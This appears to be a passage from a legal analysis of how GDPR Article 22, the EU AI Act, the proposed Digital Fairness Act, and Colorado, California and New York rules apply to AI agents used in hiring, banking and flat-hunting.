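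Australian law, however, requires little. An organisation must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information such programs use and what kinds of decisions they help to make. The warehouse manager could learn that the employer uses software to shortlist people, but would learn nothing about the job application itself. The duty also applies only if the organisation has "arranged for" the program to do the thing, so it may not apply when a recruiter quietly uses a private chat account.

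### What happened when New York employers judged their own coverage

Local Law 144 leaves each employer to determine whether its tool substantially assists a decision. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. They found 18 audits (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%).

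These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs did not carry enough weight for the law to apply. An outsider cannot distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, so the researchers called the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output, and few employers write that down.

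The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

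The low number of complaints is unsurprising. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt gives candidates no notice, so the people most likely to object do not know that a tool was used. Colorado's act has the same weakness, since an employer that considers itself outside the act will post nothing. The presumption at least limits how freely an employer can reach that conclusion, and the act requires deployers to keep records for three years. But somebody still has to ask for the records, and an enforcement staff equivalent to two-fifths of one employee will not ask often.

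### Proving that the agent made a difference

It is unclear whether an employer in Colorado must assess the agent's influence separately for each applicant. The employer gives the general notice before the decision, when nobody knows how the agent's output will affect it, so the employer can only go by how it plans to use the agent. But it owes the 30-day explanation when the technology materially influenced a particular decision that went against someone. An employer could notify every applicant and then argue that the agent made no difference to the rejection of one who lacked the driving licence the job required.

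The statute's wording is some evidence against this argument. It treats constraining, ranking and classifying as ways of affecting an outcome, which suggests that rejected applicants need not prove they would otherwise have had an interview. The opposing view is that "affects the outcome" adds nothing unless it means the outcome would otherwise have been different. That reading would make the statute very hard to enforce, because even the employer could seldom prove what would have happened. In practice, explaining all 380 refusals takes less work than sorting them by cause.

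An employer can roughly estimate a filter's effect by deleting the rule against career breaks, running the agent again and counting how many of the 310 applications now reach the recruiter. It should also repeat the run with the rule in place, because language models are not fully consistent. In the experiment on company reports by Lee and colleagues, models changed 7% of their ratings when they reread the same text. At that rate, about 22 of the 310 applications could get a different result without any change in the rule.

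The effect of omissions from a summary is much harder to measure, and an employer will almost never know whether an applicant missed out on a job because of one missing line. A second run shows what another summary would have contained, but not what the recruiter would have done with it. The employer could give a colleague the full CVs of 30 applicants and compare the colleague's choices with the recruiter's, but competent recruiters disagree anyway, and 30 cases would reveal only a large effect.

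The law can still work without that knowledge if it relies on facts that somebody can check. A good example, from the broad reading in Colorado's August notice, is whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the technology's output. An omission from an agent's summary of a CV matters less if the recruiter had the CV open on the same screen. If the recruiter had only the summary, it is fair to assume that anything the agent left out might have mattered, and to require an explanation.

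The October draft may also help applicants find out for themselves how a tool ranked or classified them. Crenshaw reports that the draft would treat the technology's final rank, classification, recommendation or other inference as personal data that the deployer must hand over on request. He opposes this rule because he fears that people could use scores to reverse-engineer a company's model. That concern is serious for fraud detection, but much less so for ranking applicants for a logistics job.

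### Search engines and spreadsheets

The usual objection to influence tests is that almost any software influences decisions. The trade association NetChoice told the Colorado department that its definition, read literally, could describe calendars, search functions and fitness wearables. That is true only of the half of the definition that NetChoice quoted. The other half requires the technology to help with a decision about an individual. The duties begin only when the technology materially influences a consequential decision, so a calendar that books 20 interviews would clearly not trigger them.

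Employers use spreadsheets to compare candidates, and New York City, California and Colorado all list spreadsheets among the tools their rules exclude. California's employment rules exclude spreadsheets and similar software only if they do not make a decision about an employment benefit. Colorado's exclusion covers only spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning or language model. Colorado's limit is useful because a user can now ask a language model inside a spreadsheet to rate every CV in a column.

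Colorado's act is less careful with search, which it excludes from "consequential decision" without any condition. The word appears next to advertising, marketing and product recommendations, so the legislature was probably thinking of search engines for consumers. An employer could nevertheless describe the agent's sift of 400 applications as a search for suitable candidates. The best reply is that the refusals are the consequential decisions and the search only influenced them, and the act covers tools that influence such decisions. California's privacy agency refused to exempt search software.

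The case for coverage is weaker for people who never applied. If a recruiter asks an agent to find 20 logistics managers on a professional network, the keywords the agent chooses determine who hears about the job. Nobody rejects the people the search misses, so the search itself may be the only decision to influence, and the act excludes it.

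## Which effects on people are serious enough to count

Laws on automated decision-making exclude decisions whose effects on a person are too minor. Losing a job opportunity is serious enough to count under all of these laws, so the exclusion hardly matters in the hiring example. It matters constantly for agents that answer customers, sort messages or run errands, because most of what they do is minor and doesn't deny anyone anything.

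Legislators usually set the threshold in one of two ways. Under the open standard in GDPR Article 22, a decision counts if it has legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. California and Colorado have closed lists of subjects, such as jobs, housing and loans. Virginia combines the two by borrowing the GDPR's phrase and defining it with a list that includes access to basic necessities such as food and water.

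### The open standard in Article 22

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status. In their 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities give the examples of cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing entry to a country.

Under the guidelines, whether an effect is "similarly significant" depends on whether the decision could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about credit, health care, jobs and university places can qualify. The authorities admit that the threshold is difficult to define precisely.

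They thought most targeted advertising would fall below the threshold, such as a fashion advertisement shown to women of a certain age in Brussels. But if a company knows that someone is in financial difficulty and keeps showing them advertisements for high-interest loans, the effect could be significant. Personalised prices can also count if they are high enough to effectively prevent a person from buying. Whether an action has a significant effect can therefore depend on the person affected.

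The amount of money involved can be small. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the customer lost a phone contract worth €10 a month, and the CJEU explained her rights without discussing whether that loss was serious enough to count.

### The lists in California and Colorado

California defines a "significant decision" as one that results in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Another firm, Wyrick Robbins, notes that the regulations expressly exclude "advertising to a consumer".

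According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, an earlier draft was wider, including insurance and decisions that resulted in "access to" a service. The 2024 draft also listed essential goods such as groceries and medicine. Dropping the words "access to" matters more for agents than dropping any one subject, because an agent can make a service much harder to reach without denying it to anyone.

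The Colorado General Assembly kept those words. Its act defines a "consequential decision" as a decision or action about a consumer that relates to the provision of something in a covered domain, or to the consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for it. The seven covered domains are education, employment, homes, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

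| Matter | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | can count | on the list | only if it may lead to an employer-employee relationship |
| Insurance claim | can count | not on the final list | on the list, with an exception for most insurers |
| Advertising | usually too minor | excluded | excluded |
| Personalised price | counts if it shuts the person out | not named | counts in a listed domain if it is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access |
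| Place in a customer-service queue | counts only if the wait does serious harm | not named | excluded unless it materially influences access in a listed domain |
| Refund from a shop | depends on the effect | not on the list | not on the list |

Each state's list is wider than the other's in some respects. For example, a platform that deactivates a self-employed driver makes a "significant decision" in California, but probably not a "consequential decision" in Colorado.

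Exemptions elsewhere in the law can also remove most of what a listed category covers. California lists financial services, but its privacy act exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal financial privacy law, which is most of the customer information they hold. Colorado's act lists health care but exempts most hospitals and health insurers, except in their role as employers. It also lists insurance claims but treats insurers as compliant if a separate Colorado law on insurance algorithms applies to them.

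### Effects that fall short of a refusal

An agent can make someone wait longer, ask them another question, give them a vaguer answer or put their request further down a list. Suppose a claims process contains ten such obstacles, and 3% of the remaining claimants give up at each one. Only about 74% (0.97¹⁰) would reach the end, so about 26% would drop out without the agent refusing any of them, even though no single obstacle looks serious.

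Under Article 22, the result depends on whether a court considers each obstacle separately or the process as a whole. Under Mike's cumulative doctrine, the court would consider them together, which makes sense if one agent put all ten in place in response to the same claim. California's wording is less promising for claimants, since the business could say that it never denied these people anything and that they simply stopped replying. Colorado's act gives people an explanation and a review after an "adverse outcome", which includes a decision that "materially reduces or restricts" access. That fits the result well, but the claimant would still have to identify a decision that caused it.

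Changes to the order of a queue matter most when what people are waiting for can run out, as with flats, medical appointments and the busiest shifts at Deliveroo. Refunds do not run out, so a customer who is third in line for one normally just waits longer.

Small effects can also add up across a group. If an agent takes a day longer to deal with messages in poor English, hardly anyone suffers much, yet immigrants as a group get worse service. Laws based on the effect on each person will usually not cover this. A claim under discrimination law is more likely to succeed, at least where the delay correlates closely enough with ethnicity or national origin.

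### A bank's customer-service agent

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles claims from customers who say they did not make a card payment. One customer disputes a payment of €600. The agent puts the claim in the slower of two queues, and five days later it asks for a police report because the customer also made two claims last year. It then asks for the report again in another format, and on day 20 it rejects the claim. Another customer, who disputed a payment of €40, gets a refund within a minute. No employee takes part in either case, so the only issue is whether the effects are serious enough to count.

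A five-day wait in the queue for a 600 euro refund is probably not "similarly significant" for most people, though it could be for someone who needs the money for rent. The customer has a better argument that the wait has a legal effect. EU payment law generally requires banks to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, so the bank is withholding money it already owes. The bank could reply that the customer still has the same right to the money and can sue for it. This is technically correct, but by that reasoning a refusal to pay would never have a legal effect.

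Colorado's act names "customer service triage" as routine, but only if it does not materially influence the provision of a listed service or access to it. The word "delay" appears in the act's rule on prices and other terms, but not in its main rule on provision and access. This could mean that the legislature left ordinary delays out of the main rule, or that the rule didn't need the word because providing a service includes providing it on time. The first reading seems more natural for a wait of a few days, but a delay of several months differs little from a denial.

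When the agent counts the customer's claims from last year against them, it evaluates how trustworthy they are, which is profiling under Article 22. Asking for a document has little effect on a customer who can easily supply it, but the effect is more serious for one who cannot get a police report and therefore loses the money.

Colorado's act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". Read broadly, this could cover everything the bank's agent does, since the agent also checks for fraud. A more sensible reading would apply the exclusion to the fraud check but not to a refusal that follows from it. Article 22 has no such exclusion, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

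Article 22 probably applies by the time the bank refuses the customer's claim, if not earlier, because the customer is being denied a legal claim to a substantial sum. In Colorado, the refusal is an adverse outcome relating to the provision of a financial service, so the bank owes the customer an explanation within 30 days unless the fraud exclusion applies. California's rules probably do not apply, even without the exemption for financial data, because the bank has denied only this claim and the customer still has an account and a card.

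Article 22 does not require an effect to be harmful, so a bank's decision to refund a customer 40 euros may, read literally, have legal effects, though nobody is likely to complain about it. In Colorado, the bank would owe that customer at most a general notice that it uses automated decision-making technology, because the outcome was not adverse.

If an online shop uses the same agent for claims about missing parcels, neither American list applies at any step, even if the parcel contained a laptop worth more than the disputed payment. Article 22 could still apply if the agent refuses the claim.

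The bank's agent may also do several tasks in one conversation. A customer might ask about exchange rates, mention losing a job, and then request a higher credit limit. Only the credit limit is clearly on the American lists, but Colorado's act lets the bank post one notice where customers start the conversation. If the agent later uses the remark about the job to refuse the increase, that refusal is a listed decision, and the customer can ask what data went into it and where the data came from. The bank therefore has to keep a record of what the agent carried over from earlier in the conversation.

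### An agent that looks for a flat

People also use agents for themselves. Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a two-room flat for under €1,200 a month. It reads 150 listings, drops 130, shows her the other 20 and writes to eight landlords.

She decided why to process the landlords' names and messages, which would normally make her a controller. But the GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and looking for a home is a good example. The CJEU has interpreted this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it did not cover a woman who put information about her fellow parish volunteers on a public website, and in *Ryneš* (2014), it did not cover a home security camera that filmed the street. Private messages to eight landlords are quite different from both. If the agent published a list of landlords to avoid, she could lose the exemption.

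The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent. If the company only carries out her instructions, it may be a processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf. If it also keeps landlords' replies to train its models, it is a controller for that use.

The tenant is not a deployer either. The EU AI Act's definition leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, and Colorado's covers only those doing business in the state. This is reasonable, since few people would want tenants to have to send landlords formal notices about the software they use.

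When a single mother uses a company's AI agent to look for a flat and it drops 130 listings, whether anyone has made a decision about her depends on why it dropped them. The agent assessed the flats if they were too expensive, but it assessed her if it dropped 30 of them because it predicted that the landlords would turn down a single mother. She may lose the chance of a home because of a prediction she never saw. She could then argue that Article 22 applies, but she needs a controller to hold responsible. The company is the obvious candidate if it designed the agent to make such predictions. If the agent made them without being designed to and the company is only a processor, she is the controller herself and has no one else to claim the right against.

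The American lists do not help her. Colorado excludes search and product recommendations, and in California nobody has denied her housing.

A landlord who lets a single flat might also object, for example if the agent dropped the listing because of one bad review. Losing one enquiry is a trivial effect, but if half the tenants in the city use the same agent and it drops the listing every time, the flat may stand empty for months. The household exemption covers each tenant, and only the company can see the combined effect.

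If a letting agency uses its own AI agent to rank the enquiries it receives, the usual rules apply, because housing is on both states' lists. The woman's chances then depend partly on how her agent described her to the agency's agent.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would turn the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

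The proposal defines an "automated system" but not an AI agent. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), lawyers at William Fry describe an automated system as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. The definition depends on what the software can do. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports the law firm Bristows's conclusion that the definition could cover simple rule-based shopping tools, and that a system stays covered even if the user approves every purchase. The proposal thus avoids the argument about human involvement that makes up so much of the debate over Article 22.

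Under Article 26, a business that offers such a system to consumers must have them choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none. Consumers can change this setting at any time. When the agent asks for confirmation, it must first give key information, including the price and the seller's identity. The article does not cover financial services. Article 27 reduces the information duties when software acts on both sides.

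The strictest rule concerns conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Legal 500 explains that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Dolejš cites Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, who hopes disclosure will keep agents from becoming "double agents".

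These rules would only partly help the woman looking for a flat. If a property portal pays her agent's provider, she would learn of the payment when the agent proposes one of the portal's flats, but not which cheaper flats it had dropped. The proposal regulates contracts that an agent proposes or concludes, whereas this agent influences her mostly by leaving out 130 listings. The existing ban on misleading omissions, which the proposal carries over, might cover some of these cases, but she would first need to find out about them.

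Two other articles cover subjects that the American lists mostly leave out. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data. Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The blog notes that Article 12 leaves out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured. An agent that advertises expensive loans to an adult in debt would therefore still have to be assessed under the general rules and Article 22.

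*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect consumers when it comes to AI agents and personalised prices. The UK has no equivalent bill, but in October four of its regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents.

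### Certainty and coverage

The usual argument for a closed list is that businesses can tell in advance whether a law applies to them. Phil Laird, general counsel of California's privacy agency, told PYMNTS that the final regulations "provide clarity for businesses". The state's chamber of commerce had argued that the wider draft exceeded the agency's legal authority and would hurt consumers as well as businesses (CalChamber, 2025). The burden on businesses is a fair concern, because a company that has to explain every small action of its agent will either stop using the agent or send explanations that nobody reads.

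Lists of covered decisions are also more practical to apply to agents. If changing credit limits is on the list, a bank can keep its agent from doing so by withholding the tool that makes the change. But no setting can stop an agent from "significantly affecting" someone, since even a wrong answer about a deadline might do that.

Lists leave out whatever the legislature did not think of or gave up in negotiations. Neither American list mentions electricity, phone service or the online account through which a small trader sells goods, although losing any of these can be worse than being refused a credit card. Businesses can also dispute whether a decision is on the list, for instance by describing a refusal as fraud prevention or a shortlist as a search. The label matters less under an open standard because the standard starts from what happened to the person.

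The main objection to an open standard is that a business cannot know how much a decision will matter to a stranger. This objection was strong when a scoring tool had only a name, an age and an income. But an agent that reads a customer's message often has more information, such as that the rent is due on Friday. A bank whose agent has received that message can hardly claim that the effect of a three-week delay was unforeseeable.

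## How the EU AI Act classifies general-purpose agents

The EU AI Act assigns most of its duties when a provider sells a system or puts it into service, before the system's effects on people are visible. It assigns them by purpose, so an agent sold for recruitment is easy to classify. A general assistant is harder to classify because an employer may use it almost entirely for recruitment, even if the provider never intended that.

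### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of the definition, and the hiring agent does too.

| Element of the definition | The hiring agent |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | software on a server |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | chooses its own steps until it asks for approval |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | adjusts its plan to what it finds, and may remember earlier vacancies |
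| "explicit or implicit objectives" | to fill the post (explicit), to avoid career breaks (implicit) |
| infers from its input how to generate outputs | derives criteria, summaries and a ranking from one instruction and 400 applications |
| outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments" | sends letters and edits the applicant database |

Some elements of the AI Act's definition of an AI system exclude very little. Adaptiveness is optional, and an agent that asks permission before every action still has some autonomy. The inference requirement excludes more, because software that only applies rules written by people does not infer anything. The Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi used a fixed age threshold that counted as automated decision-making under the GDPR, but this threshold would probably not make its software an AI system under the Act.

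Nannini and colleagues think the last element of the Act's definition of an AI system captures what separates agents from models that merely produce text. But the definition also covers a chat assistant that only writes summaries, because it lists "content" among the outputs.

The 2026 amendment to the Act mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but does not define it. The list hardly matters for recruitment, because the only Annex III systems it currently covers are biometric ones.

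Meeting the definition brings fairly light duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system. The heavy duties, including risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems.

### The route to high-risk status

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education and law enforcement. Its employment entry, point 4(a), covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

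The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed official interpretation. The guidelines will not bind courts, though the law firm PLMJ expects supervisory authorities to take them into account. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

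In the draft, the Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The recruiter's approval of the refusals, which matters so much under Article 22 of the GDPR, is therefore irrelevant at this stage. It is enough that the tool "appreciably influences" the process, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

The employment entry even covers the selection criteria, which are probably not a decision under the GDPR. In one of its examples, the Commission would exempt a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already set. The tool is high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a high-level description of the job. The hiring agent did this when it turned "experience in logistics" into a requirement of three years without a career break.

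An agent that searches professional networks for candidates is also high-risk, because the Commission thinks recruitment starts when an employer identifies potential applicants. A person the search misses still gets no letter, but the provider has to test the tool for accuracy and bias. The recruitment entry doesn't cover agents that tailor CVs or rank vacancies for applicants, because the employer does not control them.

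### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It has to show that it intends the system for at least one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
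- a preparatory task for an assessment.

An agent that corrects the grammar of rejections the recruiter has written would meet the condition on improving completed work. One that looks for inconsistencies in last year's hiring decisions could meet the condition on detecting patterns in decisions. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret all four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

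Colorado uses nearly the same phrase, "materially influence", to bring tools under its law, while the AI Act uses the absence of material influence to help explain why a tool can be exempt. It is less clear how much the phrase adds to the Act's four conditions. The Commission writes that a tool meeting one of them needs no separate risk assessment, but also that authorities should read the conditions in light of the phrase. In practice, a task probably stops being "procedural" if it changes who gets an interview.

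None of this exempts the hiring agent, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers the agent's evaluation of how well 400 people would do a job. In a very similar example, the Commission denies the exemption to a background-check tool that alerts employers to "unexplained employment gaps", among other things, because the tool profiles applicants.

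The rule on profiling also protects recruiters. If a system looks for deviations from past hiring patterns and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, the provider cannot use the exemption. This could affect an employer that wants software to identify recruiters who approve everything an agent proposes. Monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is itself a listed use.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database before selling it. A market surveillance authority can later disagree, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

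### The dates now in force

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the timetable but left most of these tests unchanged. It did not amend Articles 3(1), 6(3), 25(1) or 86, Annex III, or the definition of intended purpose. The classification rules and the main duties for Annex III systems, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

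The legislature cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was finished by then. Providers must still register exempt systems, but the law firm Steptoe notes that they have to supply less information.

The grace period for older systems may matter more for agents than the delay. If a high-risk system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to its sellers and users only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

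A conventional CV-ranking program might go unchanged for years, but the provider of a hiring agent may replace the underlying model several times a year. If the new model judges applications differently, the provider would have a weak argument that it only updated a component. A recital to the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment. An agent sold before the rules apply may never have had such an assessment, so there would be no plan to compare the change with.

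### A general assistant whose terms exclude recruitment

Suppose the employer had used a general office assistant instead of a recruitment product, and the seller's terms prohibited using it to select job applicants.

The seller would argue that its assistant is not high-risk because the Act lets the provider define a system's intended purpose, and the seller, as provider, has ruled out recruitment. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. The European Commission accepts the premise that a system is not high-risk if its intended purpose includes no listed use.

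The Commission would look at everything the provider publishes. If the materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or product positioning promote.

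A system is therefore high-risk if its seller forbids recruitment use in the terms but also offers a template called "screen these CVs". It is probably not high-risk if the seller repeats the exclusion in its manuals and advertising and the assistant declines recruitment requests. Many products could fall between these cases, with sellers advertising them for any office task but banning recruitment use deep in the terms. The Commission would probably treat these as high-risk too, because it wants limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials.

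Under the Commission's approach, a provider that never mentions recruitment is treated more strictly than one that forbids it, and a general assistant is high-risk unless its provider takes steps to limit its use. That stretches the text of Article 3(12), which refers to the use that the provider has specified. A court might decide that foreseeability belongs only in the definition of misuse. Under the opposite reading, however, a provider would benefit from leaving the uses of a general-purpose product unspecified. The Commission has the better argument about providers that stay silent, but its argument is weaker when a genuine exclusion is badly publicised.

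Nannini and colleagues describe the same problem as a dilemma for companies that build general agent platforms. A company can either restrict its platform's intended purpose, both in the contract and technically, or design the platform to meet the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. Technical restrictions are difficult because an assistant can easily refuse to "rank these applicants" but may not recognise recruitment in a request to tidy a folder that contains CVs.

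### When the employer becomes the provider

If the seller's exclusion holds, the assistant was not high-risk when the employer bought it. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it modifies the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer could argue that it modified nothing. Under the Act, only a provider can set an "intended purpose", so a customer who ignores the terms misuses the product without changing its intended purpose. On this reading, Article 25(1)(c) applies to companies that repackage a general assistant as a recruitment tool and write new documentation for it.

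However, Article 25 expressly applies to deployers, who by definition use systems. It also mentions general-purpose systems, which rarely need repackaging before someone can use them for a new purpose. If using the assistant for recruitment did not make the employer its provider, nobody would have a provider's duties for that high-risk use. The argument from misuse is not strong either, because the concept would still apply to systems that were high-risk from the start. The employer therefore probably becomes the provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

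An employer that became the provider of an agent it only subscribes to would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software whose inner workings it cannot see. Article 25(2), which the European Parliament and Council rewrote in 2026, normally requires the original provider to help. The original provider is no longer responsible for that specific system, but it must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing.

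The original provider owes none of that help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the clause that makes the employer the provider also ends the original provider's duty to assist it. In practice, the employer would have to buy a product meant for recruitment or keep the assistant away from job applications. The legislature may well have wanted this, but a small firm that pastes CVs into a chat window has little reason to suspect that it has become the provider of a high-risk AI system.

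If the seller's exclusion fails, perhaps because of the CV template, the assistant was high-risk from the start and the employer is only a deployer. The employer's duties can therefore depend on how carefully the seller worded its advertising. A seller that wrongly left its assistant unclassified could still try to pass its duties to the employer, because Article 25(1)(c) refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk".

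### Whether a prompt is enough

The employer in this example only typed an instruction, without writing code or changing settings. It is debatable whether an instruction can modify a system's purpose.

One view is that prompting an AI assistant is ordinary use. The provider built the assistant to follow instructions, and a prompt no more changes its purpose than typing a dismissal letter changes the purpose of a word processor. If every prompt could change the purpose, the assistant might become high-risk when a recruiter uploads job applications and stop being high-risk an hour later when the recruiter asks for train tickets.

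Article 25(1) supports the opposite reading, because point (b) applies to someone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, while point (c) requires only a new purpose, not a technical change. A word processor also does the same thing whatever letter is written with it, whereas an agent that can do almost anything gets its task from the prompt, so the prompt is the best evidence of what the employer intended.

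The Act sets no threshold for how regularly an assistant must be used for a task before that task counts as a new purpose. It would be sensible to distinguish between casual and settled use. A recruiter who once asks which of two cover letters reads better has hardly given the assistant a new purpose, but an employer has if it saves the instruction "you screen our applicants", connects the assistant to the mailbox for applications and uses it for every vacancy. However, even a single prompt can affect 400 people. In the hiring example, the employer handed over a whole selection procedure, which looks like a new purpose even if it happened only once.

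Instructions are less effective at lowering an agent's risk classification than at raising it. A provider cannot make a recruitment agent low-risk by telling it that a person will make the final decision, because the European Commission rejects exemptions based merely on an added requirement for human involvement. An instruction not to evaluate anyone would help only if the agent reliably followed it and the provider's documentation also described the product as not evaluating people.

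### Ten small tasks in a row

An employer might want a more limited agent that handles the paperwork and leaves the assessment to people. The table lists ten tasks for such an agent, each with the closest example or principle in the Commission's draft.

| Task | Treatment in the draft if a system does only this |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge each application | exempt as procedural |
| Convert attachments into text | exempt as procedural |
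| Mark duplicates | exempt as procedural |
| Return incomplete forms | may be exempt as procedural |
| Put CV details into a searchable database | exempt |
| Sort degrees into standard categories | may be exempt as preparatory |
| Check professional licences against a register | exempt as procedural |
| Display employment histories unaltered | may fall outside the employment entry |
| Look up the relevant rules and internal guidelines | may be exempt as preparatory |
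| Schedule interviews with people the recruiter chose | exempt as procedural |

Ten separate programs could probably do all of this without any of them being high-risk. But the European Commission would assess linked components as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts, much as the CJEU wanted to stop lenders and credit agencies from splitting a decision between them.

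The draft is inconsistent about which parts of an agentic system lose the exemption. One paragraph removes it only if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another, read literally, removes it from any component of an agentic system. Freshfields reads the guidelines as exempting only "genuinely separable" components that are strictly procedural or preparatory and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The literal reading would make an interview scheduler high-risk just because an agent runs it, which seems pointless.

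It makes more sense to assess the ten tasks together. Suppose the agent files unfamiliar foreign degrees under "other", and the recruiter then searches the database for people with a bachelor's degree. An engineer who studied in Manila does not appear in the results, even though the agent scored nobody. Sorting degrees and building a database are each harmless, but together they determine whom the recruiter finds. The exemption should not cover that combination, though it could cover the same ten tasks if the recruiter opened every file.

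The exemption for narrow procedural tasks is also difficult to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. A provider has to show what it intends the system to do, but the agent may add another task, such as marking the most promising files. In the Commission's view, ranking and applying labels such as "useful" are not narrow procedural tasks. The provider could rely on the exemption only if the agent's tools and permissions confined it to the intended narrow tasks, which would make it much like ordinary workflow software.

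Adding summaries of all 400 applications would be more doubtful. The Commission treats the display of "unaltered employment history" as possibly outside the employment entry, and "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as inside it. A summary always alters the history, because even if it contains only facts, the agent has judged some of the CV more useful than the rest. A preparatory task should have very little impact on the assessment that follows, but the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which summaries of company reports changed many ratings, suggests that summarising can have quite a large impact. A factual summary that omits the warehouse manager's most relevant job would probably fall outside Colorado's act, but the agent that wrote it may well be high-risk in the EU.

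### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the article's current wording.

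Article 86 of the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, does not require a decision to be based solely on automated processing. A recruiter who opens all 400 CVs and then chooses mainly by the agent's ranking may have taken a human decision under the GDPR, which would leave applicants with no right under Article 22 to learn how the ranking worked. They could still ask for an explanation under Article 86. If the refusals are solely automated, the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide one. Together, the two provisions leave far fewer decisions without a right to an explanation than either would alone.

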